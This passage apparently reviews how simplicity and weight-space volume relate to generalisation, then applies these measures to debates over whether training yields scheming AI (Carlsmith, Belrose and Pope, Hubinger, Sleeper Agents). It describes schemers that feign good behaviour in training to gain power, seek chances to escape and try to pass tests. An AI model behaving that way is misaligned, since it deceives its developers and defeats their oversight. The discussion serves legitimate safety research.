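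Something similar happens when a network with four neurons learns from data that a three-neuron network generated. The spare neuron can have any input weights if its output weights are zero. It can also have the same input weights as another neuron, and the two can then split the output weight in any proportion. If a four-neuron network had generated the data, there would be no such freedom. Buzaglo and colleagues use the same idea in their theorem about narrow networks to bound the share from below.

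Spare weights in a network usually can't be set as freely as the bits after a program. Bushnaq tried to store programs in a network's weights, with one ReLU neuron for each bit. A short program leaves some neurons unused, and these must not affect the rest. Very negative threshold terms make them output zero, but this restricts the values of those terms and requires the other weights to be small enough not to outweigh them. If only an eighth of an unused neuron's possible settings met these restrictions, each unused neuron would add 3 bits to the description length, and 990 of them would add 2,970 bits.

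Bushnaq could not prove that the negative base-2 logarithm of a function's share of weight space is at most the length of its shortest program plus a constant. His attempted proofs gave bounds that multiplied the program's length by a factor greater than 1, and a factor of 2 would turn a share of 2^-100 into 2^-200. He thinks the claim is false for learners in general, such as those that fit polynomials, but might hold for some networks that can run arbitrary programs within limits on time and memory.

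### From a large share to a short program

The converse, that a function with a large share of weight space has a short program, is easier to prove if the weights have limited precision and the function has a finite list of inputs. The proof uses the argument that Dingle and colleagues used for simple maps. If the network's description and the decoding instructions take 10,000 bits, a function with a share of 2^-500 has a program of about 10,500 bits. Bushnaq also expects a large volume to imply a short program, since a computer can simulate any network to a chosen precision.

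However, the decoder has to run the network with every weight setting, which may take impossibly long, and the network's description may account for most of the program. The result also depends on what counts as the same function. Settings that give nearly the same answers on the training data can disagree elsewhere, so a large combined volume doesn't guarantee that a short program can reproduce any one setting's answers on all inputs.

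Bushnaq therefore uses a stricter volume in a bound on prediction errors. He chooses a reference network and counts the weight settings whose log-probabilities differ from its own by at most ε bits on every input that might occur. Let C be the negative base-2 logarithm of their share. A learner that averages over all weight settings gives these settings a total starting weight of 2^-C, so over n examples

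learner's total surprise ≤ reference network's total surprise + n × ε + C

With C = 1,000, ε = 0.001 and 100,000 examples, the learner does worse than the reference network by at most 1,100 bits in total, or 0.011 bits per example.

Unlike Watanabe's results, this bound doesn't assume that all inputs come from one source. It still applies if a classifier trained on outdoor photographs is later given indoor ones, provided the reference network handles both and the learner keeps updating on the correct labels. But as with Solomonoff's bound, the errors can occur at any time, so nearly all of the 1,100 bits of extra surprise could come from the first few hundred indoor photographs.

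### Estimating the volume around a trained network

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, measure how far they can move a trained network's weights in a random direction before its predictions change by more than a set amount. They repeat this for many directions and use the distances to calculate the volume of the region where the predictions stay within that limit. This volume is the probability that randomly initialised weights would fall in the region.

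In a network with N weights, each distance r contributes in proportion to r^N. With only 1,000 weights, a direction that is 1% longer than another counts about 21,000 times as much. A few very long directions therefore make up most of the volume, and random sampling usually misses them. Scherlis and Belrose say the plain method's estimate is, with high probability, millions of orders of magnitude too low. They improve the estimate by sampling flatter directions more often and correcting for the uneven sampling. To find these directions, they use flatness information that the Adam optimiser already collects during training.

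For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimated probability is about one in 10^360,000,000. This corresponds to a description of about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 bits for each of roughly 31 million weights. Storing each weight as an ordinary 32-bit number would take less space, so the estimate is far from the shortest possible description. This may be because the method still misses some volume, or because it measures probability under the distribution of starting weights, which gives little probability to weights that have moved far from zero.

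Comparisons between networks may still be informative. Scherlis and Belrose trained an image classifier to fit its training data while doing badly on a separate set of images. This "poisoned" network ended up with a smaller volume than a normally trained one, even when they measured volume using only training images on which the two behaved alike. Volume also tended to fall during training, as we would expect if the networks' descriptions grew longer as they learned. But for about the first 30,000 steps, the poisoned network had the larger volume, so a large volume can also mean a network has learned less.

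When Scherlis and Belrose varied the tolerance ε, the volume changed roughly as ε^(N/2), the rate for a regular model. The local learning coefficients that other researchers measure in networks are lower than N/2. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the results differ because they measured changes in the network's predictions instead of its loss, and because the distribution of starting weights limits how much a completely flat direction can contribute to the volume.

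### Does a lower coefficient make a network easier to compress?

One way to compress a network is quantization, which rounds each weight to one of a limited number of values. Urdshals and colleagues argue that a network with a higher local learning coefficient should need more values, because it has less room for rounding errors. If the rounding grid has spacing h and the network has d weights, each grid cell has a volume of about h^d. Setting this equal to ε^λ gives the number of bits needed per weight:

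b ≈ (λ/d) × log2(1/ε)

This argument is rough because a cell can have the same volume as the region and still not fit inside it. For ε = 0.0001, the strip in the two-weight example has an area of 0.04, the same as a square with sides of 0.2. But the strip is only 0.02 wide, so rounding both weights to the same spacing would require a spacing ten times finer than the formula implies.

Urdshals and colleagues estimate λ in a large network by taking a random walk through weight settings near the trained ones, favouring those with low loss. If each setting is sampled with probability proportional to e^(-nβK), where K is its excess loss and β controls how strongly the sampling favours low loss, the volume law implies an average excess loss of about λ/(nβ), so multiplying the measured average by nβ gives an estimate of λ.

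They compared these estimates with the number of rounding values at which a model's loss rose by 0.5 nats, using training checkpoints of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights. Models with higher estimates were harder to compress. Over a large range of checkpoints, straight lines fitted the relation with an R² of 0.98 (1 is a perfect fit).

The result supports a link between λ and compressibility, but the evidence has limitations. The λ estimates rose during training, so part of the correlation may only show that both quantities increase with training. The fits also leave out some checkpoints. The formula predicts a straight line for the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of rounding values, but the reported straight line is for the number of values itself. Over a narrow range, both could look straight. Nobody knows the true λ of a large language model, so the estimates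 can't be checked directly.

### Different algorithms for the same function

The local learning coefficient can differ between two programs that compute the same function. *Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2025) shows this with Turing machines. It replaces each entry in a machine's rule table with a probability distribution over possible entries. An ordinary machine is then one point in a continuous space, and nearby points are machines that sometimes use a different entry.

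Near an ordinary machine that gives the right answers, the excess loss depends on which misreadings change the output. For each entry i and input x, let g_i(x) be the number of ways a single misreading of entry i can lead to a wrong answer. The curvature of the loss in the directions of entries i and j is proportional to the average of g_i(x) × g_j(x) over the inputs. If the machine never uses an entry, its g is zero and changing it has no effect, as with w2 in the strip. If two entries always affect the output in the same way, some combination of changes to them leaves the loss unchanged to second order.

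Error correction can make the region around a machine even flatter. If the machine recovers from any single misreading, only combinations of two or more misreadings can cause a wrong answer. The excess loss then begins with fourth-order terms instead of second-order ones, so λ is at most d/4 instead of d/2, where d is the dimension of the space. Error correction requires extra rules, so a longer program can have a lower λ than a shorter program for the same function. A Bayesian learner with enough data would then favour the longer one.

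Two algorithms may also agree only on the training inputs. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that two networks can perform equally well on the training set but generalise differently because they compute their answers in essentially different ways.

### Does a large volume mean good generalisation?

In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), Joar Skalse, who co-wrote the 2019 paper on perceptrons, criticises the use of λ to explain generalisation. He agrees that a Bayesian learner with enough data favours solutions with a low λ, but denies that a low λ has to mean a simple function. Whether it does depends on how the learner's parameters map to functions, and the general theory assumes very little about this map.

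Skalse's example is a learner that fits polynomials of degree up to 4. One parameter sets the constant term, a product of two sets the coefficient of x, and so on up to a product of five for x^4. He claims that after a single data point, this learner prefers a needlessly complex polynomial. The example doesn't seem to work as he describes. Changing the constant term always changes the prediction at the data point, so the parameter settings that fit form a smooth surface, and λ is 1/2 everywhere on it.

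His conclusion still holds, because the trick that makes a random-looking truth table simple in a new language also works on networks. Adding a fixed final step that flips a classifier's answers on a patternless half of the inputs doesn't change any of the volumes or the corresponding learning coefficients. But the large region that computed the constant function 0 now computes a patternless function, and the learner would do badly on data that follow simple rules.

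In the discussion below Skalse's post, Murfet separated the question of how a model with more parameters than examples can generalise at all from the question of why neural networks in particular generalise well on real data. He thinks singular learning theory comes close to answering the first, but agrees that it doesn't yet explain the second. Skalse replied that this was exactly his criticism. Both expect a low λ to go with simplicity in neural networks, but Skalse would study the parameter-function map directly. *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam* replies that such work can also count as part of singular learning theory.

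Another commenter gave a reason to expect the connection in ReLU networks. A ReLU network with one input computes a line made of straight pieces joined at kinks. If two neighbouring pieces have the same slope, the kink between them disappears, and the weights that set its position can vary without changing the function until that position reaches the next kink. Functions with fewer visible kinks therefore leave more weights free. The polynomial learner has no comparable freedom, because its symmetries are the same at every point. Skalse accepted that the connection probably holds for neural networks, but noted that one can build other learners for which it does not.

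They also disagreed about how to interpret volume. One reply pointed out that the total volume of a region affects only the constant term in Watanabe's formula, while λ measures how much more information it takes to make an already good solution slightly more precise. Suppose two regions fit the data equally well, but one has a constant c 1,000 times larger and a λ higher by 1. That region has more of the posterior probability until there are about 1,000 examples, and the other region has more after that.

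For a large network, the constant may matter until the dataset is much larger. With a million examples, a difference of 10 in λ contributes about 200 bits, while making a region twice as broad for each of a million weights contributes a million bits. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* raises the similar concern that the formula's error at finite data may be exponentially large in something like the number of parameters. In *Dmitry Vaintrob's Shortform*, Vaintrob describes a network whose free energy does not depend, to first order, on the region around any one singular point. Instead, the network behaves as if each neuron had a fixed number of degrees of freedom, with its input weights drawn at random from the same distribution. In such a network, λ at a single trained setting would not measure the total volume of settings that fit the data.

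## Do these measures tell us what goals training will produce?

Some AI safety researchers try to predict what goals a trained AI system will have by counting the goals that would fit its training, or by comparing how long the goals take to describe. The prediction depends on the measure, because counting functions and counting programs can lead to opposite predictions. Counting weight settings would be most relevant, but nobody seems to have done this for a system capable of hiding its goals.

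### Many goals lead to the same behaviour

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examines whether an AI system might be a schemer, meaning one that performs well in training in order to gain power later. Suppose developers train a system to collect gold coins within each training episode. A system with exactly that goal will do well. But a system whose goal is to collect as many coins as possible over all time may do equally well, if it understands that it is in training and that poor results would lead the developers to change its goal. The same is true of a system with a long-term goal unrelated to coins.

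This leads to what Carlsmith calls the counting argument. A system that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to do well in training, while a schemer can have almost any ambitious long-term goal. Since more goals would make a system a schemer, training should, other things being equal, produce one. Carlsmith relies more on a looser version, which holds that training could produce a schemer in many ways, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is reason to expect otherwise.

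He estimates a probability of about 25% that a system will scheme if it is somewhat better than human, pursues coherent goals, understands its situation, and was trained by standard methods on long and varied tasks. The figure isn't higher partly because scheming may be a poor strategy, since training might keep changing the system's goal however well it performs.

### Some goals are shorter to describe

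The simplicity argument starts from the same variety of goals. With so many possible goals, one that leads to scheming probably has a very short description, shorter than that of the goal the developers intended. If training favours short descriptions, it will favour the schemer. Carlsmith finds that discussions of this argument are often vague about what simplicity means. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger measures simplicity by the length of the code needed to write down the algorithm, which is close to description length.

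Carlsmith gives this argument little independent weight. Any capable system has to represent concepts such as honesty and human values in detail, whatever its goal, so a schemer saves only the bits that select one concept as the goal. Selecting one concept in a network with a million takes about 20 bits, so the schemer would save at most about 20 bits.

Under a prior of 2^-length, a goal whose description is 20 bits shorter than another's is about a million times as probable. But if simplicity helps only by freeing some of the network's capacity, saving 20 bits makes a negligible difference in a network with billions of weights. Carlsmith is inclined to think the effect is negligible, except perhaps early in training, when little of the network does useful work yet.

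He expects the disadvantage of the schemer's extra reasoning, such as looking for chances to escape, to outweigh the advantage of its simpler goal. Whether it does also depends on the measure. Levin's Kt adds only one bit when the running time doubles, but if a measure sets a fixed time limit, the extra reasoning might exceed it.

### Why networks should overfit but don't

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning leads to a false conclusion about ordinary networks. A network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits (fits the training examples but fails on new ones) can give almost any answers on new inputs. More functions overfit than generalise, so by this reasoning training should nearly always produce a network that overfits.

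One example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so there are about 10^430,100,828 possible functions from pairs to sums. About 10^430,096,561 of them fit all 992 problems in the training set. The share of these that get even half of the other problems right is too small for standard software to compute, yet the trained network generalised.

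Researchers can deliberately train networks that fit their training images but do no better than chance on new ones, so when a network does well on new images, the reason isn't that its design rules out functions that do badly.

Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, the rule that all outcomes are equally probable unless we have a reason to favour some of them. The rule gives different probabilities depending on how we divide up the outcomes. It gives each face of a die a probability of 1/6 if the outcomes are the faces, but if they are all the orientations in which a die could come to rest, it implies that dice often balance on a corner. Without this principle, Belrose and Pope see little reason to expect scheming to arise spontaneously and put its probability at perhaps 0.1% or less.

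In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares counting arguments to the creationist claim that evolution could not have found working proteins because nearly all possible proteins are useless. The comparison is fair to an argument that assumes training is equally likely to produce any possible outcome, but Carlsmith's looser version doesn't assume this.

### Counting programs instead of functions

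In the discussion below the post, Hubinger agrees that counting functions gives the wrong answer, but proposes counting programs or weight settings instead. Simple functions then have higher counts because of the spare bits in their programs, as in Bushnaq's argument.

For example, suppose a function has seven binary inputs, and training uses 64 of the 128 possible input combinations. Every program has 200 bits, and the machine ignores any bits it doesn't need. Suppose also that a 20-bit program computes the rule behind the training answers. A program that memorises the answers needs 20 bits of instructions, 64 bits for the training answers and 64 for the other answers, which leaves 52 bits free.

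| Behaviour | Functions that fit | Programs of 200 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the rule on all inputs | 1 | 2^180 |
| Memorises, then gives any other answers | 2^64 - 1 | about 2^116 |

Counting functions favours memorising over the rule by a factor of about 2^64, while counting programs favours the rule by about the same factor. The program count therefore fits what researchers see in trained networks.

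This count is code frequency. One of the post's authors replied that it has nothing to do with indifference, since it strongly favours short programs. Hubinger answered that it makes 0 and 1 equally likely at every bit, which leads to the preference for short programs. Both descriptions are correct, because functions can get very unequal weights even when both values of each bit are weighted equally.

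### The same count applied to goals

Counting programs doesn't remove the worry about scheming. In Hubinger's simplified model, an AI system consists of a model of the world, a search procedure and an objective. He assumes the first two take the same number of bits in every system, so only the objective matters. The shortest aligned objective, meaning one that matches what the developers want, takes *a* bits. A deceptive objective takes *l* bits to make the system pursue some long-term goal, and another *b* bits to specify which one.

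Any choice of the b bits leads to good behaviour in training. The deceptive objectives therefore have a total probability of 2^-l, compared with 2^-a for the aligned one. Here are two cases with a = 50 and b = 40, with 200 bits available for the objective:

| Case | Objective | Number of goals | Shortest description | Programs of 200 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l = 30 | Aligned | 1 | 50 bits | 2^150 |
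| l = 30 | Deceptive | 2^40 | 70 bits | 2^170 |
| l = 60 | Aligned | 1 | 50 bits | 2^150 |
| l = 60 | Deceptive | 2^40 | 100 bits | 2^140 |

The number of goals favours deception whether l is 30 or 60, and the shortest description favours alignment at both values. The number of programs favours deception when l is 30 and alignment when l is 60.

When l is 30, description length favors the aligned goal, but code frequency favors the deceptive goals as a group. This is consistent with the coding theorem because the deceptive goals produce up to 2^40 different functions. Each is far less probable than the aligned function, but their combined probability is larger.

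Hubinger thinks the shortest deceptive objective is probably shorter than the shortest aligned one, in which case both measures favour deception. He also argues that Belrose and Pope's evidence supports the opposite conclusion. In his view, networks generalise because training favours simple strategies that account for a lot of data, and deception might be such a strategy. If networks tended to memorise, he would worry much less about deception.

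The verdict depends on values of a and l that nobody has measured, and it changes easily. If deciding when to feign good behaviour took another 25 bits, the total for deception in the first case would drop from 2^-30 to 2^-55, below the 2^-50 for alignment. Another commenter pointed out that the model includes only one objective that performs well without deception, though there might be many others, such as goals that closely track the training reward but don't exactly match what the developers want. If there were 2^25 of these at 50 bits each, their total would be 2^-25, more than the total for deception. Hubinger accepted the point and defended the model as a way to avoid errors in counting, not as a realistic picture of a network.

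### Are trained networks like random programs?

Belrose and Pope see no reason to expect results about random programs to apply to neural networks. They also cite evidence that networks are biased toward functions whose outputs change little when the input changes, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour drastically in response to a subtle sign that it could escape.

The evidence from small random networks supports this preference, but it may be only weak evidence against scheming. A schemer that waits for a rare opportunity behaves normally on almost every input. A function can have a drastic exception and still be insensitive on average, like the one that outputs 1 only when every input bit is 1.

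They also object to counting goals because it assumes that a network has a separate component that holds its goal. In their view, training produces many habits that depend on context, and a goal is only a convenient description of the resulting behaviour. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously and thinks it makes scheming less likely. By the time a system understands its situation, training has already directed all its habits towards the task in each episode, and redirecting them towards long-term power would take many changes. But a system without a separate goal component could still scheme. One commenter noted that people scheme, even though it isn't clear that the human brain has such a component.

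Carlsmith answers the objection to indifference with an example. If Bob ate out in a town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants and about 100 others, the numbers are a good reason to take seriously the possibility that he ate Chinese food, even if he didn't choose at random. This defends the looser counting argument well as long as we know nothing about Bob's tastes. But we do know something about which functions training tends to produce, since it regularly avoids the far more numerous ones that overfit. Carlsmith agrees that direct evidence about what training favors could make schemers quite unlikely even if they are numerous. Similarly, the general form of the argument in *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) applies only when there is no strong reason to expect the less numerous outcome.

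A preference for simplicity could also cause problems without any scheming. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues consider training data that amount to thousands of pages of specifications for good behaviour, with many special cases. Even if that behaviour fits the data best, training may settle on a simpler pattern that fits almost as well. Under Watanabe's formula, this can happen when data are limited. More data would eventually correct this, but they wouldn't rule out a schemer that gives the right answer on every training example.

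### What researchers would have to measure

To settle the dispute, researchers would need to know what share of the weight settings that do well in training produce schemers, and whether training produces schemers in proportion to that share. Experiments on image classifiers have found both close matches and large differences between trained networks and randomly sampled networks that fit the same data.

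Hubinger would be happy to count weight settings, but says researchers don't understand them well enough. Existing volume estimates sort networks by accuracy or closeness to a reference network. To sort them by goals, researchers would need a test that can tell a schemer from a well-behaved system, and a schemer would try to pass any test it recognised.

The closest evidence may be Scherlis and Belrose's finding that their "poisoned" classifier had a smaller volume, which would suggest that training is less likely to produce schemers if schemers behaved similarly. But the poisoned classifier failed on ordinary new images, while a schemer would do well on those and misbehave only when it had an opportunity.

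A commenter on Belrose and Pope's post describes an experiment on learned goals that doesn't measure volume. Langosco and others trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand edge, and the agent learned to go right instead of seeking the coin. Moving the coin in a few percent of the training episodes was enough to fix this. The result suggests that varied data can remove an unintended goal, but this agent couldn't scheme, so its mistake showed up in training as soon as the coin moved.

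Hubinger cites his group's Sleeper Agents experiments, in which researchers deliberately trained deceptive behaviour into language models. Further safety training removed it from small models but not from large ones. He first said that this disproved the idea that training naturally removes deceptive reasoning, then conceded that "disprove" might be too strong. The experiments show that deception can persist through further training, but they don't measure how often training would produce it when nobody deliberately trains it in.

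Later work has not narrowed the range much. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats the emergence of unwanted long-term goals as the most uncertain step towards deceptive AI systems. It rates this step anywhere from very unlikely to plausible, depending on the model's inductive biases and on how people use it.
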